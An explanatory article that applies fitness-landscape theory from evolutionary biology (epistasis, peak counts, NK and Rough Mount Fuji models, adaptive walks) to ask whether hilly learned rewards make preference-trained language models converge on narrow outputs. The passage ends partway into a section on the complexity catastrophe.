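# Rugged learned rewards and premature convergence in agents trained on preferences

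## What are a learned reward, a fitness landscape and premature convergence?

Preference training uses people's choices between pairs of outputs to improve an AI system. Developers fit a scoring function, called the learned reward, to those choices, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. This is a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

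*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) cites several studies in which this stage had the side effect of making models' responses less varied, more repetitive and narrower in style, even on prompts with many good answers.

One possible explanation comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists picture evolution as a climb over a landscape in which height stands for reproductive success, and a population that only climbs can end up on a minor hill. If the learned reward is hilly in the same way, training may settle on the nearest hill, and the narrowness would then result from a search that stopped too soon. This explanation may well be wrong, and judging it requires exact definitions because several of the terms are used loosely.

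### From comparisons to a trained policy

The method began with simulated agents rather than text. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of one- to two-second clips of agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robot bodies, and trained the agents on a reward fitted to those choices. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

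For language models, preference training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a real pair of answers, though from two different models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A single recorded choice does not show which of these qualities led to the preference.

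The next step is to find scores that account for a large number of such choices. The reward model that supplies them is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r, for each answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

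Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores split the raters evenly. A gap of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 per cent. (Chess ratings work on the same principle.) Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

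−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

This loss is close to zero when the network scores the winner far above the loser, and large when it scores the loser above the winner.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons determine only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues note. Raters also compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own scale and, in the terms used below, its own landscape.

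The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over answers. The usual objective is to maximise

(average of r over the policy's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the policy for diverging from π_ref, the reference model, which is normally the model before reward training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy makes some answers far more likely than the reference model did. β sets the weight of the penalty. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then samples answers from the policy, scores them and shifts probability towards the better ones in steps of limited size.

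The penalty for moving away from the reference model exists mostly because the reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the score as at best correlated with how good the chatbot is. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, a failure known as over-optimisation. Staying near the reference model keeps the policy among the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty also maintains diversity and stops the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Later work disputes this, as the example below illustrates.

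Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Any policy implies a reward, β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets one train the policy directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of each winner relative to its loser. The policy still contains a learned reward, so one can still ask what shape that reward has.

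### Candidates, neighbours and heights

The idea of a fitness landscape goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 drew a rugged terrain of peaks and valleys (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*). Computer scientists have since applied it to many kinds of search problems. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) formally defines a landscape as a set of candidates, a height for each candidate, and a rule that determines which candidates are neighbours. A peak is a candidate higher than all its neighbours, and the global peak is the highest peak.

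A toy case helps. Describe every answer to some prompt by three yes/no features: formal or casual, technical or plain, short or long. That makes eight kinds of answer. Let two kinds be neighbours if they differ in exactly one feature, so that the eight sit at the corners of a cube and each has three neighbours. For the heights, suppose that raters want the tone to suit the content and also like brevity:

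| Kind of answer | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Casual, plain | 2 | 3 |
| Formal, plain | 1 | 2 |
| Casual, technical | 0 | 1 |
| Formal, technical | 3 | 4 |

The formal, technical, short answer is the global peak, with a score of 4. The casual, plain, short answer scores 3 and is also a peak, because the score falls to 2 if it is made formal, 1 if technical and 2 if long. An editor who changes one feature at a time and keeps only improvements will stop at this lower peak and never find the better answer.

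If the editor can change tone and content together, the two peaks become neighbours and the lower one is no longer a peak, even though no height has changed. Hansen and Mladenović (2003), in *A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search*, state the general rule that a local optimum under one choice of neighbours may not be one under another, but a global optimum is a local optimum under every choice. *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (2019) makes the same point with four yes/no variables, where flipping one variable and swapping two give different landscapes for the same problem.

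So the number of peaks in a reward depends on which changes count as one step. This is hard to settle for text, where a step might be a new word, a new sentence, a new tone or a complete rewrite. Training a language model also shifts probability among whole answers rather than editing them step by step. A peak among answers is therefore not necessarily a trap, meaning a state that the training method will not leave although a better one exists.

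The second peak in the table arises because the features interact. Formality lowers a plain answer's score by one point but raises a technical answer's by three. Geneticists use the word epistasis when the effect of one change depends on the others already made, and the NK model is a standard family of random landscapes with an adjustable amount of epistasis. A landscape is rugged if it has more than one peak or if epistasis turns some change from helpful to harmful. Srivastava and colleagues point out that if the features don't interact, so that each adds a fixed amount whatever the others are, the landscape has a single peak and every step towards it goes uphill.

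A learned reward is only a proxy for the preferences it was meant to capture, so some of its peaks may be false peaks that those preferences do not have.

### Premature convergence, mode collapse and loss of diversity

Writers on trained models often run these three together. They are different things, and a model can show one without the others.

Premature convergence is a term from evolutionary computing, where a program keeps a population of candidates, copies them with small random changes and discards the worst. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) describes it as the population collapsing into copies of one candidate, or a set of very similar ones, before it has properly explored the space. Suppose a dozen answers start out scattered over the table above, and a few reach the casual, plain, short peak before any reach the formal, technical,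 short one. Their copies replace every answer that scores below 3. Soon all twelve answers are the same, and changing any one feature lowers the score, so the answer that scores 4 is not found.

Sudholt reviews a proof of how strong this crowding can be. In the test problem, TwoMax, each candidate is a string of n yes/no features, and its height is the number of yeses or the number of noes, whichever is larger. The landscape therefore has two hills, with summits at opposite corners of the space. A population that is small relative to n, with nothing to protect its variety, will almost always gather on one hill before it has climbed the other. To cross over from the summit, a string would have to flip all n features in a single mutation, which has probability n^(−n).

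In that version the two summits are equally high, so the population becomes uniform without missing anything better. An earlier version gave one summit a bonus, so a population stuck on the other has converged prematurely. Convergence is premature when the search has missed a better solution, and uniformity alone doesn't prove that it has. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) uses a separate term, gene convergence, for the loss of variety, and cautions that this loss doesn't show whether the search reached a local or the global optimum.

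Mode collapse is a property of a policy's output distribution. A policy has collapsed when it puts nearly all its probability on a few kinds of output, whether or not better ones exist. This can happen even when the reward has only one peak. If the reward in the table were replaced with one in which formal, technical and short were each worth 0.1, with no interaction, the only peak would be the answer with all three features, and a climber could reach it from anywhere. The preferences behind this reward would be weak. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the peak over an answer that lacks one of the features only 52.5 per cent of the time.

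If the reference model gives all eight kinds equal probability and β is 0.02, the policy that maximises the objective exactly gives the peak 98 per cent of the probability, because each reward gap of 0.1 becomes a probability ratio of e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148 to 1. This happens even though the optimisation did not get stuck or miss a better answer. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective generally behaves this way when β is small, since linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Sinha and colleagues use the term mode collapse only for problems where several outcomes are of comparable quality. The example also fits this narrower use, because raters would care little which of the neighbouring answers they got.

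*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the best policy under the penalty gives every output some probability if the reference model does. This is also true in the example, where the casual, plain, long answer keeps a probability of about three in ten million, but hardly any user would ever see that answer. A definition of collapse that counts such a policy as diverse is wrong for most purposes, so the definition above includes the words "nearly all".

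Loss of diversity, the weakest of the three notions, means only that outputs vary less than before. With the same reward but β raised to 0.1, the peak gets 39 per cent, up from 12.5. Its three neighbours get about 14 per cent each, and the other four kinds share the remaining 18. Measured by entropy, the spread is equivalent to 5.7 equally likely kinds of answer, down from 8. With β at 0.02, it was equivalent to 1.1. The policy has narrowed without collapsing, though the difference is one of degree. Losing some variety may also be an improvement, as when a model stops naming Jacob Zuma as the current president.

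Narrowness is therefore poor evidence of ruggedness. A model that gives everyone the same answer could be stuck on a minor peak of a rugged reward, or it could be at the only peak of a smooth one, doing exactly what the objective rewards. Ruggedness in a learned reward causes the narrowness seen in trained models only if the reward has several peaks under a neighbour rule that matches how training moves, training gets caught on those peaks, and the result is narrower than the objective would have made it anyway. No published study appears to have measured the ruggedness of a language reward model the way biologists do for genes and proteins, so the case has to draw on two literatures that developed separately.

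The remedy depends on why training converges on a narrow policy. If training gets trapped at a local optimum, better search should help, such as restarts from different points or a population of policies. If the objective itself favours a narrow policy, better search will only find that policy sooner, so the objective has to change.

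## When do interactions between features produce more than one peak?

The eight answers scored earlier had two peaks because formality lowered the scores of plain answers and raised those of technical ones. Most interactions between features do not create a second peak. Biologists have worked out which kind of interaction can, and how many peaks to expect from a given amount of interaction. Their results hold for any rule that assigns a score to each combination of features, so they apply to rewards as well as fitness, provided the features describe the answers well and changing one feature counts as one step.

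### Magnitude, simple sign and reciprocal sign epistasis

With only two features, tone and content, there are four kinds of answer, which can be drawn as the corners of a square. Each row below is a possible set of scores, and the last row repeats the scores of the short answers in the earlier example.

| Interaction | Casual, plain | Formal, plain | Casual, technical | Formal, technical | Peaks |
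|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Magnitude epistasis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Simple sign epistasis | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, measure an interaction by how far the result of both changes departs from the sum of the separate effects:

ε = f(formal, technical) + f(casual, plain) − f(formal, plain) − f(casual, technical)

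With no interaction, ε is 0. In the magnitude row, ε is 4. Formality adds 1 to a plain answer and 5 to a technical one, so it always helps, but by different amounts. In the simple sign row, ε is −4. Formality adds 2 to a plain answer and takes 2 from a technical one, while technical content helps whatever the tone. In the reciprocal row, ε is 4 again, but the effects of both features change sign. Technical content takes 2 from a casual answer and adds 2 to a formal one. This leaves two peaks at opposite corners.

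All three kinds of epistasis in the table have the same size, but only one produces a second peak. A change flips between helpful and harmful only if the interaction opposes the change's own effect and is larger than it. An interaction of −4 outweighs a benefit of 2 but not a benefit of 5, so only formality flips in the simple sign row.

Reciprocal sign epistasis in preferences means raters dislike each of two changes alone but like them together, or the reverse. This happens easily when people want a moderate amount of something. Suppose raters' ideal answer has 150 words and they mind each missing or surplus word equally. The current answer has 50 words, a worked example would add 100, and a caveat would add 120. Either addition alone improves the answer, but both together bring it to 270 words, which is worse than adding neither. The answer with only the example is a peak, and so is the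 slightly worse answer with only the caveat.

*On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* describes the same mechanism in biology, where selection for an intermediate trait value can turn a square without sign epistasis into one with reciprocal sign epistasis. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* gives the example of two mutations that each halve fitness by pushing a protein's activity away from its optimum, in opposite directions. Together they cancel out and fitness recovers. Pahujani and Krug explain that a landscape has one peak if its height depends on an additive total, such as word count, and always rises with it, but can have several if the height rises and then falls as the total increases.

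The locations of peaks depend only on which point in each pair of neighbours scores higher. Taking the exponential of every score would therefore change the amount of epistasis but not move any peak.

### Why a second peak requires reciprocal sign epistasis

Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues proved in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2011) that a landscape with more than one peak must contain at least one reciprocal square. The argument starts with two peaks on a landscape where no two candidates have the same height. Among all the routes between the peaks that change one feature at a time, it uses the one whose lowest point, v, is highest.

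Since every neighbour of a peak is lower than the peak, v lies between the two peaks. The candidates just before and after v on the route, a and b, are higher than v. Going from a to b takes two changes, and making them in the opposite order leads through a different candidate, w. If w were higher than v, going through w instead would raise the lowest point of the route, which contradicts the choice of route. So w is lower than v, and the four candidates form a square whose two highest corners, a and b, are opposite each other, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

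In the earlier example, the best route between the two peaks passes through the formal, plain, short answer, which scores 2. A route that makes the two changes in the other order passes through the casual, technical, short answer, which scores 1.

Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) later proved, in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, that n peaks require at least n − 1 reciprocal squares. They link each candidate that isn't a peak to its highest neighbour, which produces n separate trees, one for each peak. They then link the two high corners of every reciprocal square and prove that these links join all the trees together. Joining n trees takes at least n − 1 links, so there must be at least n − 1 reciprocal squares. Riehl, Phillips and colleagues (2022) reached the same bound by a different method in *Occurrences of reciprocal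 sign epistasis in single- and multi-peaked theoretical fitness landscapes*.

For rewards, the theorem is most useful for ruling out multiple peaks. If no two changes ever reverse each other's value, for instance because correctness, clarity and brevity always help, the reward has a single peak, so there is no lower peak where training could get stuck.

The proofs assume that neighbours never tie. Srivastava and colleagues cite work by Ivankov and Zorin showing that a landscape with ties can have several peaks without any sign epistasis between single changes, though it must then have a reciprocal pattern between composite changes. Human raters are often indifferent between two answers, but a reward model will rarely give them exactly the same score.

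### Why reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee a second peak

The converse of the theorem is false, because a third feature can provide a way around the dip. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) gives an example with three mutations, in which a population gains the third mutation, then the other two, and then loses the third. The same can happen with answers, as in the next table, where the third feature is whether the answer includes a worked example.

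| Kind of answer | No example | With example |
|---|---|---|
| Casual, plain | 3 | 4 |
| Formal, plain | 2 | 6 |
| Casual, technical | 1 | 5 |
| Formal, technical | 8 | 7 |

The four answers without an example form a reciprocal square. The casual, plain answer would be a peak if these were the only answers, but it is not a peak of the whole cube. From there, an editor can add an example (4), make the answer formal (6), make it technical (7) and then drop the example (8), raising the score at every step. This path takes four changes instead of two, but it leads to the best answer, which is the cube's only peak.

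The detour depends on simple sign epistasis. An example helps every kind of answer except the formal, technical one, so its effect changes from positive to negative along the route. Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* that uphill routes which make a change and later undo it exist if and only if the landscape has simple sign epistasis. They also note that simple sign epistasis without reciprocal sign epistasis lengthens some routes but leaves a single peak, which is always reachable.

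A landscape can have a single peak even when almost all of its squares are reciprocal. Riehl and colleagues construct single-peaked landscapes on N features in which 2^(N−3) · (N² − 5N + 8) − 1 of the 2^(N−3) · (N² − N) squares are reciprocal. That is 1 in 6 for three features, 64 per cent for ten and 96 per cent for a hundred. Their method starts from a landscape in which every square is reciprocal, then adds a feature that improves every candidate, so the former peaks are no longer peaks. In a reward, a single quality that always raises the score could have the same effect, provided that the answers with that quality form a single-peaked landscape.

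According to *Polytopes, graphs and fitness landscapes* (2012), Crona and colleagues proved that a landscape must have several peaks if it has reciprocal squares and no simple sign epistasis. Applying this sufficient condition means checking every square, and twelve yes/no features give 67,584 squares. Poelwijk and colleagues argue that no condition on local interactions alone can be sufficient.

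At most half of all candidates can be peaks, because two neighbours cannot both be peaks. With N binary features, the maximum is therefore 2^(N−1), a limit that *Higher order epistasis and fitness peaks* (2017) credits to J. B. S. Haldane (1931). Reaching it requires interactions among three or more features at once. If features interact only in pairs, the maximum falls from 4 to 3 for three features and from 8 to 6 for four.

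### Random landscapes with adjustable ruggedness

These theorems set only wide limits. A landscape on ten features, for example, can have anywhere from 1 to 512 peaks. To find out how many peaks are typical, theorists generate landscapes at random and count their peaks.

The best-known recipe is the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed with colleagues in the 1980s. N is the number of features and K is the number of other features that each one interacts with. Wang and Dai (2019), in *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes*, write the height of a candidate s as an average of N contributions:

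F(s) = (1/N) · [f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N], where fᵢ depends on feature i and K others

Each contribution comes from a table of random numbers with one entry for every combination of values of the K + 1 features involved. If K is 1 and tone interacts with content, the contribution of tone has four possible values, one for each combination of tone and content. Changing a feature replaces only its own contribution and those of the features that depend on it.

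When K is 0, the features don't interact, so there is one peak. When K is N − 1, every contribution depends on every feature, so changing any feature replaces all N contributions, and the new height is independent of the old one. This case is called the House-of-Cards model, after the mathematician John Kingman's remark that a mutation brings down the "house of cards" evolution has built.

Counting peaks in the House-of-Cards model is easy. A candidate and its N neighbours have N + 1 independent random heights, and each is equally likely to be the highest. A given candidate is therefore a peak with probability 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of peaks is

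2^N / (N + 1)

With two settings per feature, the average number of peaks is 2 for three features, 93 for ten and about 50,000 for twenty. Individual landscapes stay fairly close to the average. Pahujani and Krug's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 6 for ten features. Features with more than two settings raise the count. Ten features with three settings each, such as short, medium and long, give an average of about 2,800 peaks.

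Pahujani and Krug use this result to settle an old dispute between Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Wright expected landscapes with many features to have many peaks. Fisher thought peaks would be rare, since a candidate must beat its neighbours in every direction at once. Both were right in the House-of-Cards model, because as the number of features grows, the share of candidates that are peaks shrinks towards zero while the number of peaks grows without limit.

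*Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt et al., 2017) cites several studies in which the House-of-Cards model overestimated the ruggedness of measured fitness landscapes. It would also be an implausible model of preferences, since it implies that fixing one typo makes an answer's score unpredictable.

The Rough Mount Fuji model is a more plausible compromise. It adds random bumps to a steady slope:

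F(s) = −c · d(s, s*) + ξ(s)

Here s* is a reference candidate, usually a very good one, and d counts the features in which s differs from it. The constant c is the steepness of the slope, so each feature changed to match s* adds c to an answer's reward on average. The term ξ(s) is an independent random number for each candidate, which represents effects particular to its combination of features.

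Whether interactions produce more than one peak depends on the size of the slope, c, relative to the bumps. Ribeca and colleagues calculate the share of each kind of square when the bumps are uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum. If c is at least as large as that maximum, there is no sign epistasis and hence only one peak. If c is half the maximum, 8 per cent of squares have reciprocal sign epistasis and 27 per cent have simple sign epistasis. With no slope, the model becomes the House of Cards, and squares with reciprocal, simple and no sign epistasis each make up a third.

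### Predicting the number of peaks from one correlation

The NK and Rough Mount Fuji models adjust ruggedness in different ways, so comparing them requires a common measure. One such measure is the correlation of effects, γ (gamma). A change has some effect on a candidate, and may have a different effect if one other change is made to that candidate first. γ is the correlation between these two effects over all candidates and pairs of changes. It is 1 when there is no epistasis and 0 in the House-of-Cards model, where the first effect gives no information about the second.

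For the original table of eight answers, γ is 0.2. Every change can be made in either direction, so the effects average to zero and the correlation is the average product of paired effects (2/3) divided by the average squared effect (10/3). In that table, length has the same effect whatever the tone and content, but changing either tone or content reverses the effect of the other, which lowers the correlation.

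Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, show that for a broad class of random landscapes γ and N are enough to give the expected number of peaks. The class consists of what they call unstructured Gaussian landscapes. In these the heights follow a joint normal distribution, and no feature or group of features is special. The formula is

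expected peaks = 2^N · ∫ φ(x) · Φ(x · √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^N dx

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and the integral runs over all x.

The formula comes from calculating how often all N possible changes to a candidate make it worse. Without epistasis, the N effects are independent and each is negative half the time. A candidate is then a peak with probability 2^(−N), which gives one peak among 2^N candidates. Epistasis gives the effects at a given candidate a correlation of (1 − γ)/2, because a candidate that is unusually high tends to be higher than all its neighbours. This correlation makes it more likely that every change makes the candidate worse. The variable x represents what the N effects have in common.

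The next table gives the results for ten features. Its K column shows the corresponding NK model with interactions spread evenly, for which Ribeca and colleagues' formulas imply γ = 1 − K/(N − 1). Their formulas also give the shares of simple sign and reciprocal squares. For example, the reciprocal share is (2/π) · arcsin((1 − γ)/2).

| γ | K | Simple sign squares | Reciprocal squares | Expected peaks |
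|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 28% | 6% | 6.7 |
| 0.56 | 4 | 34% | 14% | 22.4 |
| 0 | 9 | 33% | 33% | 93.1 |

Even fairly weak epistasis produces several peaks. At γ = 0.8, a change's effect in one setting still predicts its effect in the next setting well, yet a typical landscape has six or seven peaks. The theorem requires only five or six reciprocal squares for that many peaks, but the landscape has about 735, so the theorem's minimum is a poor estimate of the actual number.

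In the table, at γ = 0.8, more than four-fifths of the squares with sign epistasis have only the simple kind, which adds no peaks by itself. Someone testing a reward model therefore cannot conclude that the reward has many peaks just because the value of many features reverses with context.

Ghafari and colleagues argue that γ predicts the number of peaks better than overall roughness, which is how far the heights depart from the best purely additive description. A peak depends on comparisons between neighbours, and a large departure from additivity may leave all of those comparisons unchanged, as in the magnitude row of the first table. They tested this on landscapes of three or four mutations taken from published experiments. Measures of local epistasis such as γ accounted for 35 to 61 per cent of the variation in the number of peaks (r²), and measures of overall roughness for 18 to 38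 per cent.

The advantage is clear, but local measures left two-fifths to two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Many of the small landscapes were subsets of the same larger experiments, so they are not independent tests. The average number of peaks followed the formula closely in landscapes of three to five mutations, but a model with a quite different arrangement of interactions fitted almost as well, so we cannot tell from landscapes of this size which arrangement is typical.

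### Which features interact

The formula assumes that interactions are spread evenly over all features. Hwang and colleagues showed that the number of peaks also depends on how the interactions are arranged, although early work on the NK model had suggested that N and K alone fixed it.

Interactions can also form clusters. Suppose ten features fall into two blocks of five, with random House-of-Cards heights inside each block and no interaction between blocks. In a reward, one block might cover style, such as tone and vocabulary, and the other layout. Each block has 2⁵/6, or about 5.3, peaks on average. Any peak of one block combined with any peak of the other is a peak of the whole, so the total is about 28. If the interactions were spread evenly with the same γ of 0.56, the total would be 22.

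Ghafari and colleagues describe the effect of clustering as limited, which is true on their logarithmic scale. For long strings of features with many interactions each, clustering the interactions raises the share of candidates that are peaks to roughly the square root of the share when interactions are even. If one candidate in a million is a peak when interactions are even, about one in a thousand is a peak when they are clustered.

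Confining the interactions to a few features has a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. If ten of a hundred features interact as in the House-of-Cards model and the other ninety don't interact at all, the landscape has 93 peaks, because each of the ninety has one best setting and so adds none. The overall γ is 0.991. If the same amount of epistasis were spread evenly over all hundred features, the formula would give about 75,500 peaks. Mild concentration can raise the number of peaks, because the features that still interact do so more strongly, but Ghafari and colleagues find that strong concentration sharply reduces it.

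Preferences over answers are probably closer to the concentrated case, though nobody seems to have measured this. Correctness and relevance improve almost any answer, while the best tone, length and format depend heavily on each other and on the audience. If only three yes/no features interact, there are at most four peaks, and two on average even when the interactions are random, however many other features raters care about.

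The number of peaks can also stay small even when every feature takes part in some interaction. Hwang and colleagues study a star-shaped NK model in which a few central features take part in all the interactions. Suppose the audience and the format are the central features of a reward. Once both are fixed, the other features no longer affect one another, so each has one best setting. If each central feature has two options, there are four combinations, so the reward has at most four peaks.

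We therefore couldn't tell from an estimate of γ alone whether a reward model had a hundred peaks or tens of thousands. We would also need to know which features interact.

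## Does a landscape with many peaks always trap a search?

Where a search ends depends on where the uphill routes lead, where the search starts and how it chooses its next step, so the number of peaks alone does not determine whether it gets trapped. One landscape can have hundreds of low peaks that few searches reach, while another with only two peaks can stop half of all searches at the lower one.

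### Uphill walks and basins

Biologists often model the search as an adaptive walk, which moves from one candidate to a higher neighbour until it reaches a peak. This approximates a large population in which useful mutations are so rare that each one spreads to every member before the next appears. A random uphill walk chooses among the higher neighbours with equal probability, while a greedy walk always moves to the highest one.

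A route is accessible if every step goes uphill. A direct route takes only as many steps as there are features to change, while an indirect route is longer because it changes some feature more than once. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish two kinds of basin around a peak. The adaptive basin contains every starting point with an accessible route to the peak, and the greedy basin contains only those from which a greedy walk ends there. A starting point can be in the adaptive basins of several peaks but in the greedy basin of only one.

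The original table of eight answers has two peaks, which score 4 and 3. Each peak has an adaptive basin of six answers, and four answers belong to both basins. The higher peak has a greedy basin of six answers, and the lower peak has one of two. A greedy walk from a randomly chosen answer therefore ends at the higher peak 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random uphill walk.

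### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether many peaks impede evolution in practice. The study used dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim inhibits. Varying nine DNA letters in the enzyme's gene gives 4⁹, or 262,144, variants. The researchers grew the mutant bacteria together in the drug and sequenced their DNA to see which variants multiplied. This let them measure the fitness of 99.7 per cent of the variants.

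Most variants had a broken enzyme. The team analysed a landscape of 18,019 working variants and 117,159 broken ones connected to them. It has 514 peaks, of which 408 are less fit than the natural gene and only 74 have high fitness. Yet 76.5 per cent of a million simulated adaptive walks from random starting points ended at one of the 74 high peaks. In more realistic simulations, where several mutants could compete at once, 73.1 per cent of populations reached one of these peaks.

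The sizes of the basins explain this result. Half of the high peaks could be reached from at least 69 per cent of the landscape, whereas the typical low peak could be reached from just 28 variants. The walks that reached a high peak were also short, averaging 5.6 steps.

The walks that failed mostly had bad starting points. When Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 starting points, 209 points never led to a high peak. Overall, 23.5% of walks failed, and walks from those 209 points made up about 21 of those percentage points. Chance had more influence on which high peak a walk found, since walks from a typical starting point reached 31 different ones. Preference training starts from one reference model rather than from a random point, so a high average success rate would matter little if that model were a bad starting point.

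The DNA sites that a bacterial regulatory protein binds are a second example. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (2024) reports 2,092 peaks among 17,765 variants of the binding site, and only 58 of those peaks are stronger than the natural site.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, checked how general such results are. They simulated walks on six measured landscapes and counted how many ended at the highest 14 per cent of peaks, the same proportion as in the enzyme study. Between 32.4 and 96.9 per cent of walks did so, depending on the landscape. The lowest share was for a fluorescent protein's landscape, although under 1 per cent of its variants are peaks. In the enzyme landscape with all measured variants included, 1.6 per cent of variants are peaks and 69.1 per cent of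 walks reached the high ones.

Li and Zhang also corrected the original paper's claim that the enzyme landscape has about as many peaks as a completely random one. It has between 9 and 35 per cent as many, depending on whether the random landscape is made by shuffling the fitness values of all variants or only the working ones. Walks on artificial Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of the same size and ruggedness generally did even better than walks on the enzyme landscape. The high success rate therefore needs no special biological explanation, but it is not typical of all rugged landscapes.

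### Why high peaks can have large basins

An uphill walk cannot end at a peak lower than a point it has already passed. Low peaks can therefore stop only walks that are still low, while high peaks can stop walks at almost any stage. Li and Zhang found that higher peaks had larger adaptive basins in all six measured landscapes, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.97. The fluorescent protein landscape had the strongest correlation but the lowest success rate, because walks do not always take the uphill routes that exist within a large basin.

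Having many possible routes also helps a search. Suppose two candidates differ in ten features, one is the lowest of all, the other is the highest, and all the others have random heights. The ten changes can be made in 10! orders. Each order passes through nine other candidates, and the probability that their heights increase at every step is 1/9!. On average, 10!/9! = 10 direct routes go uphill all the way, and indirect routes add more. Srivastava and colleagues cite a calculation that in large House-of-Cards landscapes with four settings per feature, the average peak is accessible from 52.8 per cent of all candidates.

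In the enzyme landscape, one position in the protein mattered far more than the others. Almost all working variants have one of two chemically similar amino acids there, and 78 per cent of the walks that reached high peaks began with a change to one of them. Correctness might play a similar role in a reward if fixing an error raised the score more than any change of style, and if the good answers were all close to one another once they were correct.

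Diminishing returns make peaks accessible too. Suppose adding a feature always helps less, or hurts more, when the answer already has other features. Then every direct route to a peak is uphill from any answer that has only some of the peak's features, or all of them and more. The earlier example of raters who want 150 words works this way. An editor can reach either peak by adding to the bare answer or by cutting from the answer with both additions. But the worse peak is just as accessible as the better one, so diminishing returns don't guarantee a good result.

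### Few peaks can still block the way

Some landscapes have relatively few peaks but are hard to cross. Srivastava and colleagues explain that in the NK model with a small, fixed K, the chance of finding any accessible route between distant candidates falls to zero as the number of features grows. Each feature interacts with so few others that some reciprocal squares persist whatever values the other features take, so no detour can avoid them. The original table of eight answers has such a square, because changing the length does not remove the dip between the two combinations of tone and content.

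In the Rough Mount Fuji model, by contrast, even a slight overall slope makes the reference candidate accessible with high probability in large landscapes, despite their many peaks.

Within a single landscape model, more rugged landscapes usually trap more searches. When Li and Zhang increased the random part of Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, the share of walks reaching the highest 14 per cent of peaks fell from 96.3 to 26.4 per cent. Peak counts are therefore informative for comparing landscapes that are built alike, but misleading when the landscapes' interactions are arranged differently. Nobody yet knows how the interactions in a language reward are arranged.

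A search may also lose little by missing the global peak. Suppose a reward adds up ten independent pairs of features, each scored 3, 2, 1 or 4, like tone and content in the short answers. This landscape has 1,024 peaks. A random uphill walk is equally likely to end with a 3 or a 4 on each pair, so it reaches the global peak only once in 1,024 tries on average. But its average final score is 35 out of a possible 40, compared with 25 for a random answer.

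### The complexity catastrophe

Getting trapped on a local peak is much worse when every component interacts with all the others. Kauffman noticed that in NK landscapes of this kind, where K is N − 1, the local peaks sink towards the average height as N grows. He called this the complexity catastrophe.

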